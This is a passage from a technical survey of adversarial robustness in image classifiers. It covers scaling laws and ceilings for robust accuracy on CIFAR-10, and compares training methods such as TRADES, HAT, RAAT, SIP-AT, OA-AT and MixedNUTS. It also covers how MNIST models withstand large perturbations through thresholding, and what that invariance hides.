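If both parameters and images are in short supply, the obvious question is how far more of each would take robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, always with ε = 8/255, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the TRADES loss on the test set, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A/N^α is the loss from having too small a network, and B/D^β is the loss from having too few images. These two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, so E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images.

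The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. Because the exponents α and β are small, halving the first term requires a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second requires about 20 times as many images.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the distance between the statistics of synthetic images and those of real ones. An FID of 0 means a perfect match. They varied FID by changing the generative model and the number of steps it took to produce an image. In their fit, E is proportional to (1 + FID)^0.16 and B to (1 + FID)^−0.28, so poorer images raise the lowest achievable loss and reduce the gain from adding more of them.

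To turn losses into accuracies they fitted a straight line, in which robust accuracy is 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. Together with the constants above, it gives these limits for an infinitely large network trained on infinitely many images:

| Synthetic images | FID | Lowest possible loss | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator stopped after 7 steps | 6.79 | 0.67 | 76% |
| Best generator in the study | 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
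| Hypothetical perfect generator | 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

The last row is the predicted ceiling near 90%. Without better images, the same formula allows no more than about 84%.

The formula predicts well near the data used to fit it. The top model, with 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, has 366 million parameters and processed 500 million images, counting repeats, so it lies outside the range of the fit. With those values and an FID of 1.65, the formula gives a loss of 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.56, or about 0.70, and a robust accuracy of 73.6%. The fit uses accuracy under a PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack, so the prediction is about a point too low.

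The fit also implied that the previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point higher than the previous record.

Human performance on these attacked images was about 90% in the paper's own small study. By the paper's estimate, training a model to match it would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. That is about 700 million times the compute used to train the top model, and the estimate assumes perfect synthetic images.

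The 10^30 figure is very sensitive to the exact target, because the computation required rises very steeply near the ceiling of 89.8% robust accuracy. By the published constants, 10^25 operations would give about 86%, and multiplying the computation by another 100,000 would add less than three points, bringing the result to about 89%. No amount of computation would reach a target above the ceiling. Although the exact exponent therefore means little, the estimate is good evidence that scaling this recipe to 90% is impractical.

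The uncertainty in the ceiling comes mainly from the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate formula, which describes the worst images better, and obtained E = 0.52. On the same straight line, this puts the ceiling at about 87%. Including or excluding small networks trained on very large datasets matters less, moving E only between 0.49 and 0.48.

A third fit, a plain power law through the lowest loss reached at each level of computation, has no floor. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations, lower than the 0.56 and 0.55 that the other two formulas treat as the minimum for such images. On the straight line, that loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of 88%, against 80% from the simpler formula with a floor. Bartoldson and colleagues stress that the three approaches agree fairly well on how to divide computation between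 network and data. But their accuracy predictions differ by eight points well before the ceiling, and the training runs all lie too far from it to settle which is right.

The conversion from loss to accuracy is another weak point. A straight line fits the observed models closely, but it gives 126% accuracy at zero loss, so the relationship can't stay linear all the way down. The ceiling is at a lower loss than any of these models reached, and nobody has checked whether the line still fits there.

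The scaling runs isolate the effects of network size, number of images and image quality on robustness, for WideResNets trained with one method at one ε. They don't measure how much clean accuracy is lost. A different architecture or training method could also have a different floor. The floor may come partly from the test, since people would also label some of the attacked images differently.

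## Trials of training methods meant to lower the cost

Besides using more images and larger networks, researchers have tried to recover clean accuracy by changing the loss, the attacks used in training, the targets for attacked images and the output layer, and some have combined two classifiers. Almost any of these changes can raise clean or robust accuracy by lowering the other, so judging a method requires both figures, along with those of a baseline that uses the same network and data. Below, "frontier" means the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy that known methods reach. A method shifts the frontier if it raises one accuracy without lowering the other, and only moves along it if it trades one for the other.

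### TRADES and its weight β

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of images that a model mislabels without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, so an attack can push them across. PGD training uses a single loss for both. TRADES has a term for each:

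min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the set of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, and x′ is any image within ε of x. The first term is the ordinary loss on x. The second term grows as the outputs for x and x′ differ more. It doesn't contain the label y, so only the first term penalises the network for mistaking a dog for a cat.

The weight β (1/λ in the paper) sets the balance, and β = 0 gives ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. The last column below shows the robust accuracy gained per point of clean accuracy lost, relative to the row above.

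| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Points gained per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.3 |

The first points of robustness reduce clean accuracy much less than the last ones. Raising β from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by one point. On MNIST, with a small network and ε = 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16% and raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65%.

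Changing β moves a model along the frontier, but it is less clear whether TRADES also shifts the frontier compared with PGD training. In 2019 it appeared to, as a WideResNet-34-10 trained with β = 1 had 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% under PGD, against 87.30% and 47.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. Later comparisons under AutoAttack are less favourable. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained each of two networks three times with each method. TRADES was 0.9 points more robust on both, but its clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower on ResNet-18 and 2.1 points lower on WideResNet-28-10. With current training settings, TRADES seems to be mainly a convenient way to choose the balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

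### Unlabelled and synthetic images

Zhang and colleagues point out that unlabelled images can contribute to the penalty in TRADES, since the penalty doesn't use labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues used such images differently in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), one of several papers that year to introduce robust self-training. An ordinary classifier, trained on the labelled images, first assigns labels to a large unlabelled collection. A second network then trains adversarially on both sets. It therefore learns to reproduce the ordinary classifier's answers on many more images, and to keep giving those answers under attack.

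Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) tested self-training on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. Self-training gave higher clean and robust accuracy than plain adversarial training for every size of labelled training set they tried. The improvement was largest for small sets, where plain adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy most. They also proved that self-training removes the trade-off in a simple linear model.

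With plain adversarial training, the loss of clean accuracy shrank as the labelled set grew, whereas Tsipras and colleagues reported the opposite pattern. Their evidence was stronger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, so the pattern may not extend reliably from digits to photographs.

Synthetic images now serve the same purpose as the unlabelled collection, and they have a much larger effect than any change of loss. Wang and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 models without additional images, and no method exceeded 87.54% clean accuracy or 52.10% accuracy under AutoAttack. The three RobustBench models with the same architecture that were trained with 10 or 20 million synthetic images all exceed these figures, by at least 4.6 and 11.8 points respectively. Their losses and training schedules also differ, so the images may not account for the whole improvement. But the methods below, which do not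 change the data, rarely gain more than two points of robust accuracy without losing clean accuracy.

### Smaller margins for images near a boundary

The margin of an image is its distance from the nearest decision boundary. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, argue that adversarial training enlarges margins more than robustness requires. The enlarged region around one class then includes ordinary images of another.

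Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) adds deliberately mislabelled images to the training set. To make each one, it doubles the perturbation of an attacked image and labels the result with the class that an undefended network predicts for the attacked image. The network being trained must then keep its prediction at the original attack size but change it at twice that size, which holds the decision boundary between the two sizes.

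On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues list HAT at 59.19% clean accuracy and 23.75% under AutoAttack. Their own TRADES runs reached 55.39% and 24.51%, and their PGD runs 56.56% and 25.02%. HAT has higher clean accuracy and lower robustness than either, so it seems to exchange one for the other without improving the trade-off. But the HAT figures come from another group's training runs, and differences in settings could hide a small improvement.

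Wang and colleagues tested how much images near a decision boundary matter in adversarial training. They selected the CIFAR-10 training images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly but would misclassify under an attack of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. Shrinking the training perturbation to 0.8/255 for these images improved clean accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged. When they shrank it for the other images instead, the model lost much of its robustness. Perhaps the model would misclassify images so close to a boundary under a full-strength attack however it was trained, so training on full-strength perturbations of them mostly distorts the boundary.

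Their method, RAAT, uses a smaller perturbation for these images and adds a term to the loss. To compute this term, RAAT takes two augmented copies of a training image, such as two different crops, attacks each copy, and blends the results in some proportion, say 30 to 70. The term trains the network to make its output on the blend match a 30-to-70 blend of its outputs on the two unattacked copies. This encourages the output to change gradually between images.

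The table gives averages of three runs on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 8/255. MART puts extra weight on images that the network gets wrong, and Cons-AT trains the network to give consistent outputs for two attacked copies of an image. RAAT++ is a version of RAAT with a loss similar to MART's.

| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, robust |
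|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| MART | 77.93% | 46.70% | 82.78% | 50.89% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 86.90% | 50.83% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |
| RAAT++ | 79.70% | 47.50% | 82.80% | 52.10% |

Compared with PGD training, RAAT slightly improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on both networks. On ResNet-18, its lead over Cons-AT is under 0.3 points on each measure, about the same as the variation between runs. The paper's summary of improvements makes the gains look larger because it takes the better of RAAT and RAAT++ in each column. On the WideResNet, RAAT has the best clean accuracy and RAAT++ has the best robust accuracy, but RAAT++'s clean accuracy is 4.7 points lower than RAAT's.

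The gains look larger under weaker attacks. On the WideResNet, RAAT's robust accuracy was 2.4 points higher than PGD training's under 10-step PGD, but only 0.8 points higher under AutoAttack. MART's 1.8-point advantage on ResNet-18 disappeared under AutoAttack.

The gains shrink over strong baselines too. Wang and colleagues also compared published methods on PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18. Plain PGD training, with the network's parameters averaged over the course of training, reached 83.50% clean accuracy and 49.89% under AutoAttack, beating several specialised methods on both measures. Two of these, GAIRAT (78.70% and 37.70%) and MAIL (79.50% and 39.60%), put more weight on images near a boundary, the opposite of what HAT and RAAT do. Adding RAAT to ReBAT, one of the strongest methods compared, raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to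 51.65%. Because ReBAT already included parameter averaging, this is the best evidence for RAAT.

### Leaving the important pixels unaltered

Another way to weaken the training attack is to leave part of each image unperturbed. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) assume that adversarial training stops a network from using details that are easy to disturb but useful for recognising ordinary images. Their method, SIP-AT, therefore protects the parts of each training image that matter most for its class. People can mark these parts by hand, but for CIFAR-10 Redgrave and Czajka computed them from a robust network, choosing the smallest set of pixel values that accounted for half of the total gradient. In testing, the attacker could alter every pixel.

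Their results under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs, differ sharply between the two networks:

| Network and training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 74.39% | 68.33% | 62.14% | 49.59% | 28.40% |
| ResNet-18, SIP-AT | 82.34% | 77.69% | 72.40% | 60.15% | 35.10% |
| WideResNet-34, PGD | 83.85% | 80.07% | 75.96% | 66.31% | 45.52% |
| WideResNet-34, SIP-AT | 86.07% | 81.26% | 75.73% | 63.04% | 36.50% |

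SIP-AT improves every measure on ResNet-18, but the baseline is very weak. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD reached 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% accuracy at 8/255, beating SIP-AT on both, the second by 11.6 points. On the WideResNet, where the baseline is stronger, SIP-AT gained 2.2 points of clean accuracy and lost 9.0 points of robustness at 8/255. That is a poor trade of robustness for accuracy, and the claim in the paper's title holds only for the smaller network.

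Redgrave and Czajka argue that small perturbations are more dangerous than large ones because people can't see them. In a study with 330 participants, people detected the changes in more than 80% of bird photographs altered at 8/255, but rarely noticed changes of 1/255. If someone checks the images, it may be reasonable to give up robustness at 8/255 for accuracy at 1/255. But many classifiers run without anyone checking their inputs, so human detection can't make up for their lost robustness at 8/255.

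### Oracle-aligned training

Addepalli and colleagues designed oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT) to ease the conflict, described earlier, that arises when an image altered by up to 16/255 no longer matches its original label. OA-AT uses a blended target for images that may have changed class. Nobody labels these images during training, so the program treats each image according to how it constructed it.

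1. For the first quarter of training, attacks stay within 4/255. The limit then rises steadily and reaches 16/255 at the end.
2. Until the limit reaches 12/255, the target for every attacked image is the network's own output on the unaltered image. As in TRADES, the true label enters through a separate loss on the unaltered image.
3. Above 12/255, training alternates between two kinds of attacked image.
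   - For images that may have changed class, a standard attack with a limit of at least 16/255 makes a strongly altered version. The program trims the change to the current limit, and the network trains on the trimmed version. The target is α times the output on the original plus 1 − α times the output on the strongly altered version.
   - For images that should still look the same, the attack maximises the loss minus λ times a perceptual distance from the original. The target is the output on the original alone.

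Suppose the network gives "frog" a probability of 90% on the original and 30% on the strongly altered version, which looks partly like a deer. With α = 0.8, the target for "frog" is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. The method uses the network's response to the strongly altered image in place of human judgement. Addepalli and colleagues justify this by observing that large attacks on robust networks tend to produce recognisable features of another class.

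The perceptual distance, LPIPS, compares the features that a neural network computes for two images, rather than their pixels. It agrees well with human judgements of similarity. LPIPS could distinguish images that had changed class from images that hadn't when the features came from a robust network, but not when they came from an undefended one. OA-AT therefore computes the distance with an averaged copy of the network being trained. It uses the distance to steer the attack away from changes that people would notice, not to sort finished images into two groups.

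The baseline is AWP, the combination of TRADES and parameter perturbation described earlier. The last two columns below show accuracy under two attacks that don't use gradients and mostly leave the apparent class unchanged.

| Network | Clean, AWP | Clean, OA-AT | AutoAttack 8/255, AWP | AutoAttack 8/255, OA-AT | Gradient-free 16/255, AWP | Gradient-free 16/255, OA-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
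| ResNet-18 | 80.47% | 80.24% | 49.87% | 50.88% | 27.20% | 29.56% |
| ResNet-34 | 83.89% | 84.07% | 52.44% | 53.22% | 27.69% | 30.76% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 85.36% | 85.32% | 56.17% | 58.04% | 30.87% | 35.31% |

The method raises robust accuracy on every network, by 0.8 to 1.9 points at the usual perturbation limit, and hardly changes clean accuracy, so it improves the trade-off between the two. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, clean accuracy also rose, from 91.91% to 94.61%.

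Without the blended target and the perceptual distance, a ResNet-18 had 77.16% clean accuracy (the run with a gradually rising ε described earlier). Adding both raised clean accuracy by 3.1 points and robustness to the GAMA attack at 8/255 by 0.9 points, but lowered robustness to GAMA at 16/255 by 2.2 points. Part of this fall may be harmless, because GAMA at 16/255 can change what a picture shows, while the test still counts only the original label as correct. Under Square Attack, whose images mostly keep their appearance, the fall was 0.9 points.

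The advantage over AWP was also larger on high-contrast images, which rarely change class at this perturbation size. One would expect this if OA-AT mainly adds robustness to changes that people would ignore. But the experiment doesn't measure how often the network and people agree.

### Different features and a different output layer

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) changes how a network learns its internal features. The attack moves an image's features away from those of its own class and towards those of other classes, and training then pulls features of the same class back together. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 1.86 points lower than with ordinary training, and the model was more robust than earlier models trained by comparing features in this way. The best results came from adding TRADES and synthetic images, which makes it harder to tell how much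 the new loss contributed.

Wang's distance-based output layer, described earlier, does not change the features. In an ordinary output layer, the score for a class is close to zero when the feature vector is nearly perpendicular to that class's weights, so a small change in the features changes the score by a large proportion. The distance to a class prototype is rarely close to zero, so the same change affects it proportionally less. According to Wang, this makes a distance-based layer more robust but less sensitive to real differences between classes.

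This argument concerns the scores, but an attack succeeds only if it changes their order. With fixed prototypes, choosing the smallest distance ‖z − w‖ is the same as choosing the largest value of z·w − ‖w‖²/2, where z is the feature vector and w the prototype. This is an ordinary output layer with a constant added for each class. Any real gain must therefore come from where the prototypes lie or from letting them vary. Wang's layer mixes stable prototypes with others computed from the current batch of images, so the label it gives an image can depend on the rest of the batch.

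On CIFAR-10, the layer lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points and raised robustness by 1.6 to 5.6 points. On CIFAR-100, two of three networks kept their clean accuracy and gained 0.4 and 1.8 points of robustness. That would shift the tradeoff between the two if the result holds up against attacks by other researchers.

### Mixing two classifiers

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) needs no further training. It averages the class probabilities of a trained robust network and a trained ordinary one, with weight α (at least one half) on the robust network. The method relies on the researchers' finding that many robust networks are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack.

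The ordinary network is often very confident when an attack fools it, so Bai and colleagues discard its confidence and count its chosen class as having probability 1. If the two networks disagree, the method uses the robust network's choice when that network gives its own choice a probability higher than the ordinary network's choice by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.25 when α = 0.8. When the robust network misclassifies an unaltered image, its margin is usually below this threshold, so the ordinary network corrects the mistake. The margin usually stays above the threshold when the robust network classifies an attacked image correctly.

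Before mixing, MixedNUTS adjusts the robust network's scores so that large leads over the second-highest score grow and small ones shrink. It searches 512 combinations of the adjustment's three parameters for the one that lets the fewest mistakes on unaltered images pass the threshold, while 98.5% of the correct answers under attack still pass.

On CIFAR-10, mixing raised clean accuracy from 93.27% to 95.19% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 69.71%. Bai and colleagues strengthened AutoAttack for this test because discarding the ordinary network's confidence obstructs gradients. On CIFAR-100, mixing raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.87 points. They also mixed two WideResNet-34-10 networks, one trained ordinarily and one with TRADES at β = 6. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the mixtures offered better combinations of clean and robust accuracy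 than TRADES networks with intermediate values of β. A larger TRADES network with as many parameters as the mixture did no better than the original TRADES network, though its training settings may not have suited its size.

The mixture is a classifier, so these results show that one system can combine 95.19% accuracy on unaltered images with 69.71% under AutoAttack. But they don't show that adversarial training can produce such a classifier. The robust network inside the mixture still mislabels 6.73% of unaltered images, as it did alone. The ordinary network still has no defence against attacks, so under attack the mixture depends on the robust network to outweigh the ordinary network's output, and it keeps most, but not all, of the robust network's robustness. If a training method removed the trade-off within one network, that network would match the ordinary one on unaltered images, and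 mixing the two would help little.

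## MNIST models trained against very large perturbations

Making a classifier robust lowers its clean accuracy far less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, even at the much larger ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. For some years this made robust digit recognition look almost solved, and researchers went on to train models at ε = 0.4.

### Why the problem looked nearly solved

The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 1,024 units. With ordinary training, it correctly labelled 99.2% of the clean test images, but only 6.4% under a single-step attack at ε = 0.3. PGD training at the same ε lowered clean accuracy to 98.8%, adding 40 errors among the 10,000 test images.

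The robust network correctly classified 93.2% of the images under a 40-step PGD attack and 89.3% under the strongest attack listed, which used 100 steps and 20 random restarts. Its accuracy never fell below 95.4% under attacks that were built on a substitute network without access to the robust one.

Later training runs reduced even the small loss of clean accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a larger network that reached 99.50% clean accuracy with ordinary training. PGD training at ε = 0.3 gave 99.43% clean accuracy and 93.83% accuracy under AutoAttack. EDAC, a newer form of adversarial training, raised these to 99.51% and 95.02%. Tsipras and colleagues had reached only 97.37% clean accuracy at the same ε, so most of their loss of accuracy probably came from the network or the training settings.

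### From 0.3 to 0.4

Tramèr and colleagues trained the 2017 architecture with PGD at four limits and attacked each model at 0.3 and 0.4.

| Training ε | Accuracy under PGD at 0.3 | Accuracy under PGD at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

Robustness stops almost exactly at the perturbation limit used in training. When a model is trained at 0.3, its prediction stays the same on 92% of images at that limit, but on 7% at 0.4. Training at 0.4 raises the figure at 0.4 to 90% without lowering the figure at 0.3, so the larger limit is better, judging by this table alone.

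### Proofs of robustness

PGD can miss a harmful change, so the true figure for the last model may be lower than 90%. A certified model rules this out for at least part of the test set. The usual method on MNIST is interval bound propagation (IBP), which represents each pixel as a range of values, such as 0 to 0.4 for a black background pixel. Each layer then turns its input ranges into ranges that must contain its outputs.

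Mao and colleagues illustrate this with the small network 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU and the whole network both give values between 0 and 2. This proves that the output is never negative for these inputs, without testing them individually. In a classifier, the same calculation gives a lower bound on the correct class's lead in score over each other class. If all these bounds are above zero, no perturbation within ε can change the predicted label.

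The ranges are often much too wide, because interval arithmetic ignores relationships between units. If two units always have the same value between 0 and 1, their difference is 0, but the method can only place it between −1 and 1. Certified training therefore adjusts the network until these loose ranges are narrow enough. Ordinary PGD training doesn't do this, and when Mao and colleagues ran a verifier on their PGD-trained networks for up to 1,000 seconds per image, it certified none of the first ten.

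Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), a different group from the one behind TRADES, improved certified training at large ε in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. Interval bounds are loosest early in training, so their method, CROWN-IBP, starts with tighter bounds computed backwards from the output and gradually switches to plain intervals. It also raises ε from zero during training.

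Their best certified network at ε = 0.4 had 97.83% clean accuracy. It was provably robust on 87.94% of the test images, and a 200-step PGD attack left 90.53% correctly classified, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. A version trained at ε = 0.2 had 98.83% clean accuracy. Doubling ε therefore lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point, compared with 5 to 16 points when Addepalli and colleagues doubled it on CIFAR-10.

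*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) describes an improved form of IBP training with lower clean and certified error than CROWN-IBP at ε = 0.4 on the same short schedules. More recent comparisons mostly stop at ε = 0.3. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos searched automatically for the best settings of four methods at that size in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). Plain IBP, the oldest of the four, had the highest certified accuracy, 94.00%, with 98.52% clean accuracy. The other methods came within a percentage point of it, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that certified training has probably reached a barrier on this benchmark.

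Zhang and colleagues' best certified accuracy at 0.3 was 92.98%, so the gain over seven years is about one percentage point. Some of that gain may come from better proofs, since the 2026 study used a slower and more exact verifier. The search also used the test images to select settings, a common practice in this field that Kaulen and colleagues found to inflate results on CIFAR-10.

Even so, a certified accuracy of 94.00% is high. It slightly exceeds the 93.83% that the PGD-trained network of Mao and colleagues achieved under AutoAttack, which is not a proven figure. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network with the best certified accuracy in their comparison reached 35.41%, and it labelled only 54.28% of unaltered images correctly.

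### How thresholding removes the perturbation

Classifiers can withstand such large perturbations on MNIST because most pixels are so close to black or white that rounding removes the change. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, considered a classifier that rounds every pixel at 0.5 before passing the image to a neural network. Rounding has little effect on accuracy on clean MNIST images.

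An attacker can push a pixel across the 0.5 threshold only if it starts within ε of it, which means between 0.2 and 0.8 at ε = 0.3, and between 0.1 and 0.9 at ε = 0.4. These are mostly the grey pixels along the edges of a stroke. Rounding removes any change to the remaining pixels, so the network receives nearly the same picture as before the attack.

Tests by Tramèr and colleagues suggest how much rounding the input matters. They included ABS, a classifier built on generative models of the digits, and Binary-ABS, a version that rounds its input. Under attack, ABS was 8% accurate at ε = 0.3 and 0% at 0.4, while Binary-ABS was 77% and 60% accurate. The Binary-ABS figures may be too high, because rounding leaves an attack without a useful gradient and the attack on both models had to estimate one.

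Adversarial training arrives at a similar solution without anyone building it in. Mądry and colleagues inspected the filters of their robust MNIST networks and found that the first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each of the three had a single nonzero weight, so it looked at one pixel at a time and computed

ReLU(αx − β)

where x is the pixel value and α and β are learned constants. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the output is zero for every pixel up to 0.5. A background pixel that starts below 0.2 then has no effect at ε = 0.3, whatever the attacker does to it. The layer passes on three copies of the image with different thresholds. By subtracting one such copy from another, a later layer could produce a steep step from 0 to 1, which is close to rounding.

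Learned thresholds may also explain why robustness ends abruptly. Mądry and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply just beyond the training limit of 0.3. Training at 0.3 does not require the network's thresholds to be safely above 0.4. Most background pixels are at or near 0, so an attacker who can lift one of them past a threshold can lift almost any of them.

But thresholding is only part of the defence. The robust networks also had sparse second-layer filters and strongly uneven biases towards particular digits, perhaps because some digits are easier to attack. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand and left out adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. An attacker can still exploit the grey edge pixels to some extent, so the later layers have to learn to tolerate changes there.

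The protection is also specific to the ℓ∞ norm. An attacker who may change only a few pixels, but each by any amount, can turn black pixels white and cross any threshold. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network trained with PGD at 0.3 in ℓ∞ and found that it had 0% accuracy under an attack that changed up to 25 pixels.

### What the threshold hides

Rounding removes faint strokes that people can see, along with the attacker's noise. Jacobsen and colleagues show pairs of images that look like different digits to a person, such as a 1 and a 4, but become identical after rounding at 0.5. A classifier that rounds its input has to give both images the same label.

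This becomes serious between ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.4. If an attacker draws a false stroke on the background of a pure black-and-white digit and fades the real ink, the false stroke reaches ε and the real ink falls to 1 − ε. These values are 0.3 and 0.7 when ε is 0.3, and 0.4 and 0.6 when ε is 0.4.

| ε | Background | False stroke | Real ink | Step from background to false stroke | Step from false stroke to real ink |
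|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

Once ε passes one third, the false stroke is closer in brightness to the real ink than to the background. At ε = 0.4, it looks like part of the digit, and people relabel many images altered at this limit. A threshold at 0.5 still removes the stroke completely, so the classifier's prediction doesn't change, which counts as correct on the robustness test.

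### The limit at 0.5

At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every test image into the same uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better under attack than one that ignores its input.

Suppose a classifier labels this square "3". The attacker can then make it output "3" for every image of another digit, so its robust accuracy can't exceed the share of 3s in the test set. The same holds for whichever digit it assigns to the square. With ten classes of similar size, the highest possible robust accuracy is therefore about 10%, which a classifier can reach by always outputting the most common digit.

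This bound can also show that a robustness test was faulty. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier study that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. No classifier can reach that figure, so the study's single-step attack must have missed most of the harmful changes.

The bound implies no loss of accuracy below ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.49, a pure black-and-white digit can fade to a background of 0.49 and ink of 0.51. A person would see an almost uniform grey, but a threshold at 0.5 still recovers the digit perfectly. On pure black-and-white digits, a classifier that first rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 could therefore keep its full accuracy until ε reaches 0.5, where it falls to chance.

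### Collapse to a single answer

Some networks' predictions stop depending on the image well before ε reaches 0.5. Mądry and colleagues trained a series of MNIST networks of increasing size at ε = 0.3. The smallest had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 fully connected units. Under PGD training, the small networks predicted the same digit for every image, although networks of the same size classified the digits accurately after ordinary training.

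This outcome is unsurprising given the loss function. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, whatever the picture, has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, and no attack can raise it. A network that uses the pixels but can be fooled may have a much higher loss under attack. If a network is too small to read digits robustly, ignoring the picture gives it a lower loss under attack, so training moves it towards that solution.

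Jacobsen and colleagues use the constant classifier as the extreme case of robustness, since no perturbation can change its prediction. Its prediction also stays the same when the image changes into another digit. They conclude that a robust model should be checked separately for accuracy, sensitivity to changes that don't affect the correct label, and invariance to changes that do.

### Why clean accuracy gives little warning

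A collapsed network is easy to spot because its clean accuracy is about 10%, but clean accuracy barely drops in a network large enough to learn thresholds. When Mao and colleagues tripled ε from 0.1 to 0.3, clean accuracy fell from 99.47% to 99.43% with PGD training and from 99.58% to 99.51% with EDAC, or by four and seven images in 10,000. At ε = 0.4, the certified network of Zhang and colleagues still labelled nearly 98% of unaltered images correctly.

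The problem doesn't show up in test accuracy because the test images resemble the training images too closely. Tramèr and colleagues note that MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so even an infinitely large dataset of this kind might not contain the altered digits to which people give a new label. A model that ignores faint strokes makes few extra mistakes on the test set because such strokes are rare there.

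On such a dataset, models can also benefit from features that have little to do with how people read digits. One example from Tramèr and colleagues is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. Among handwritten digits in general, this number should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, since it depends on the pen and the size of the writing. In MNIST, however, it predicts 8s fairly well, and an attacker with ε = 0.4 can hardly change it, so a model can use it to improve both clean and robust accuracy.

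More varied images make excessive robustness harder to learn. Tramèr and colleagues repeated the training with an attacker who slightly rotated and shifted each digit before changing its pixels. For ε of 0.25 or more, training converged reliably only if it started at ε = 0.2 and raised ε in small steps. High robust accuracy also became harder to reach as ε grew.

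## Human labelling studies on MNIST

Two papers by the same five researchers report how people read altered MNIST digits. Jacobsen and colleagues presented the first version at a workshop in 2019, and Tramèr and colleagues extended it in 2020 with larger perturbations, handmade images and a certified model. In the 2020 results, robust models often keep the original label on digits that people now read differently, and an undefended model does so less often. The 2019 results supported the finding about robust models but not the comparison with an undefended model.

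### How the researchers made the images

An attacker looking for a sensitivity example can follow the model's gradient. Nobody has a gradient for human judgement, so Jacobsen and colleagues used real digits of other classes as a guide. Their method doesn't consult any of the models they later tested:

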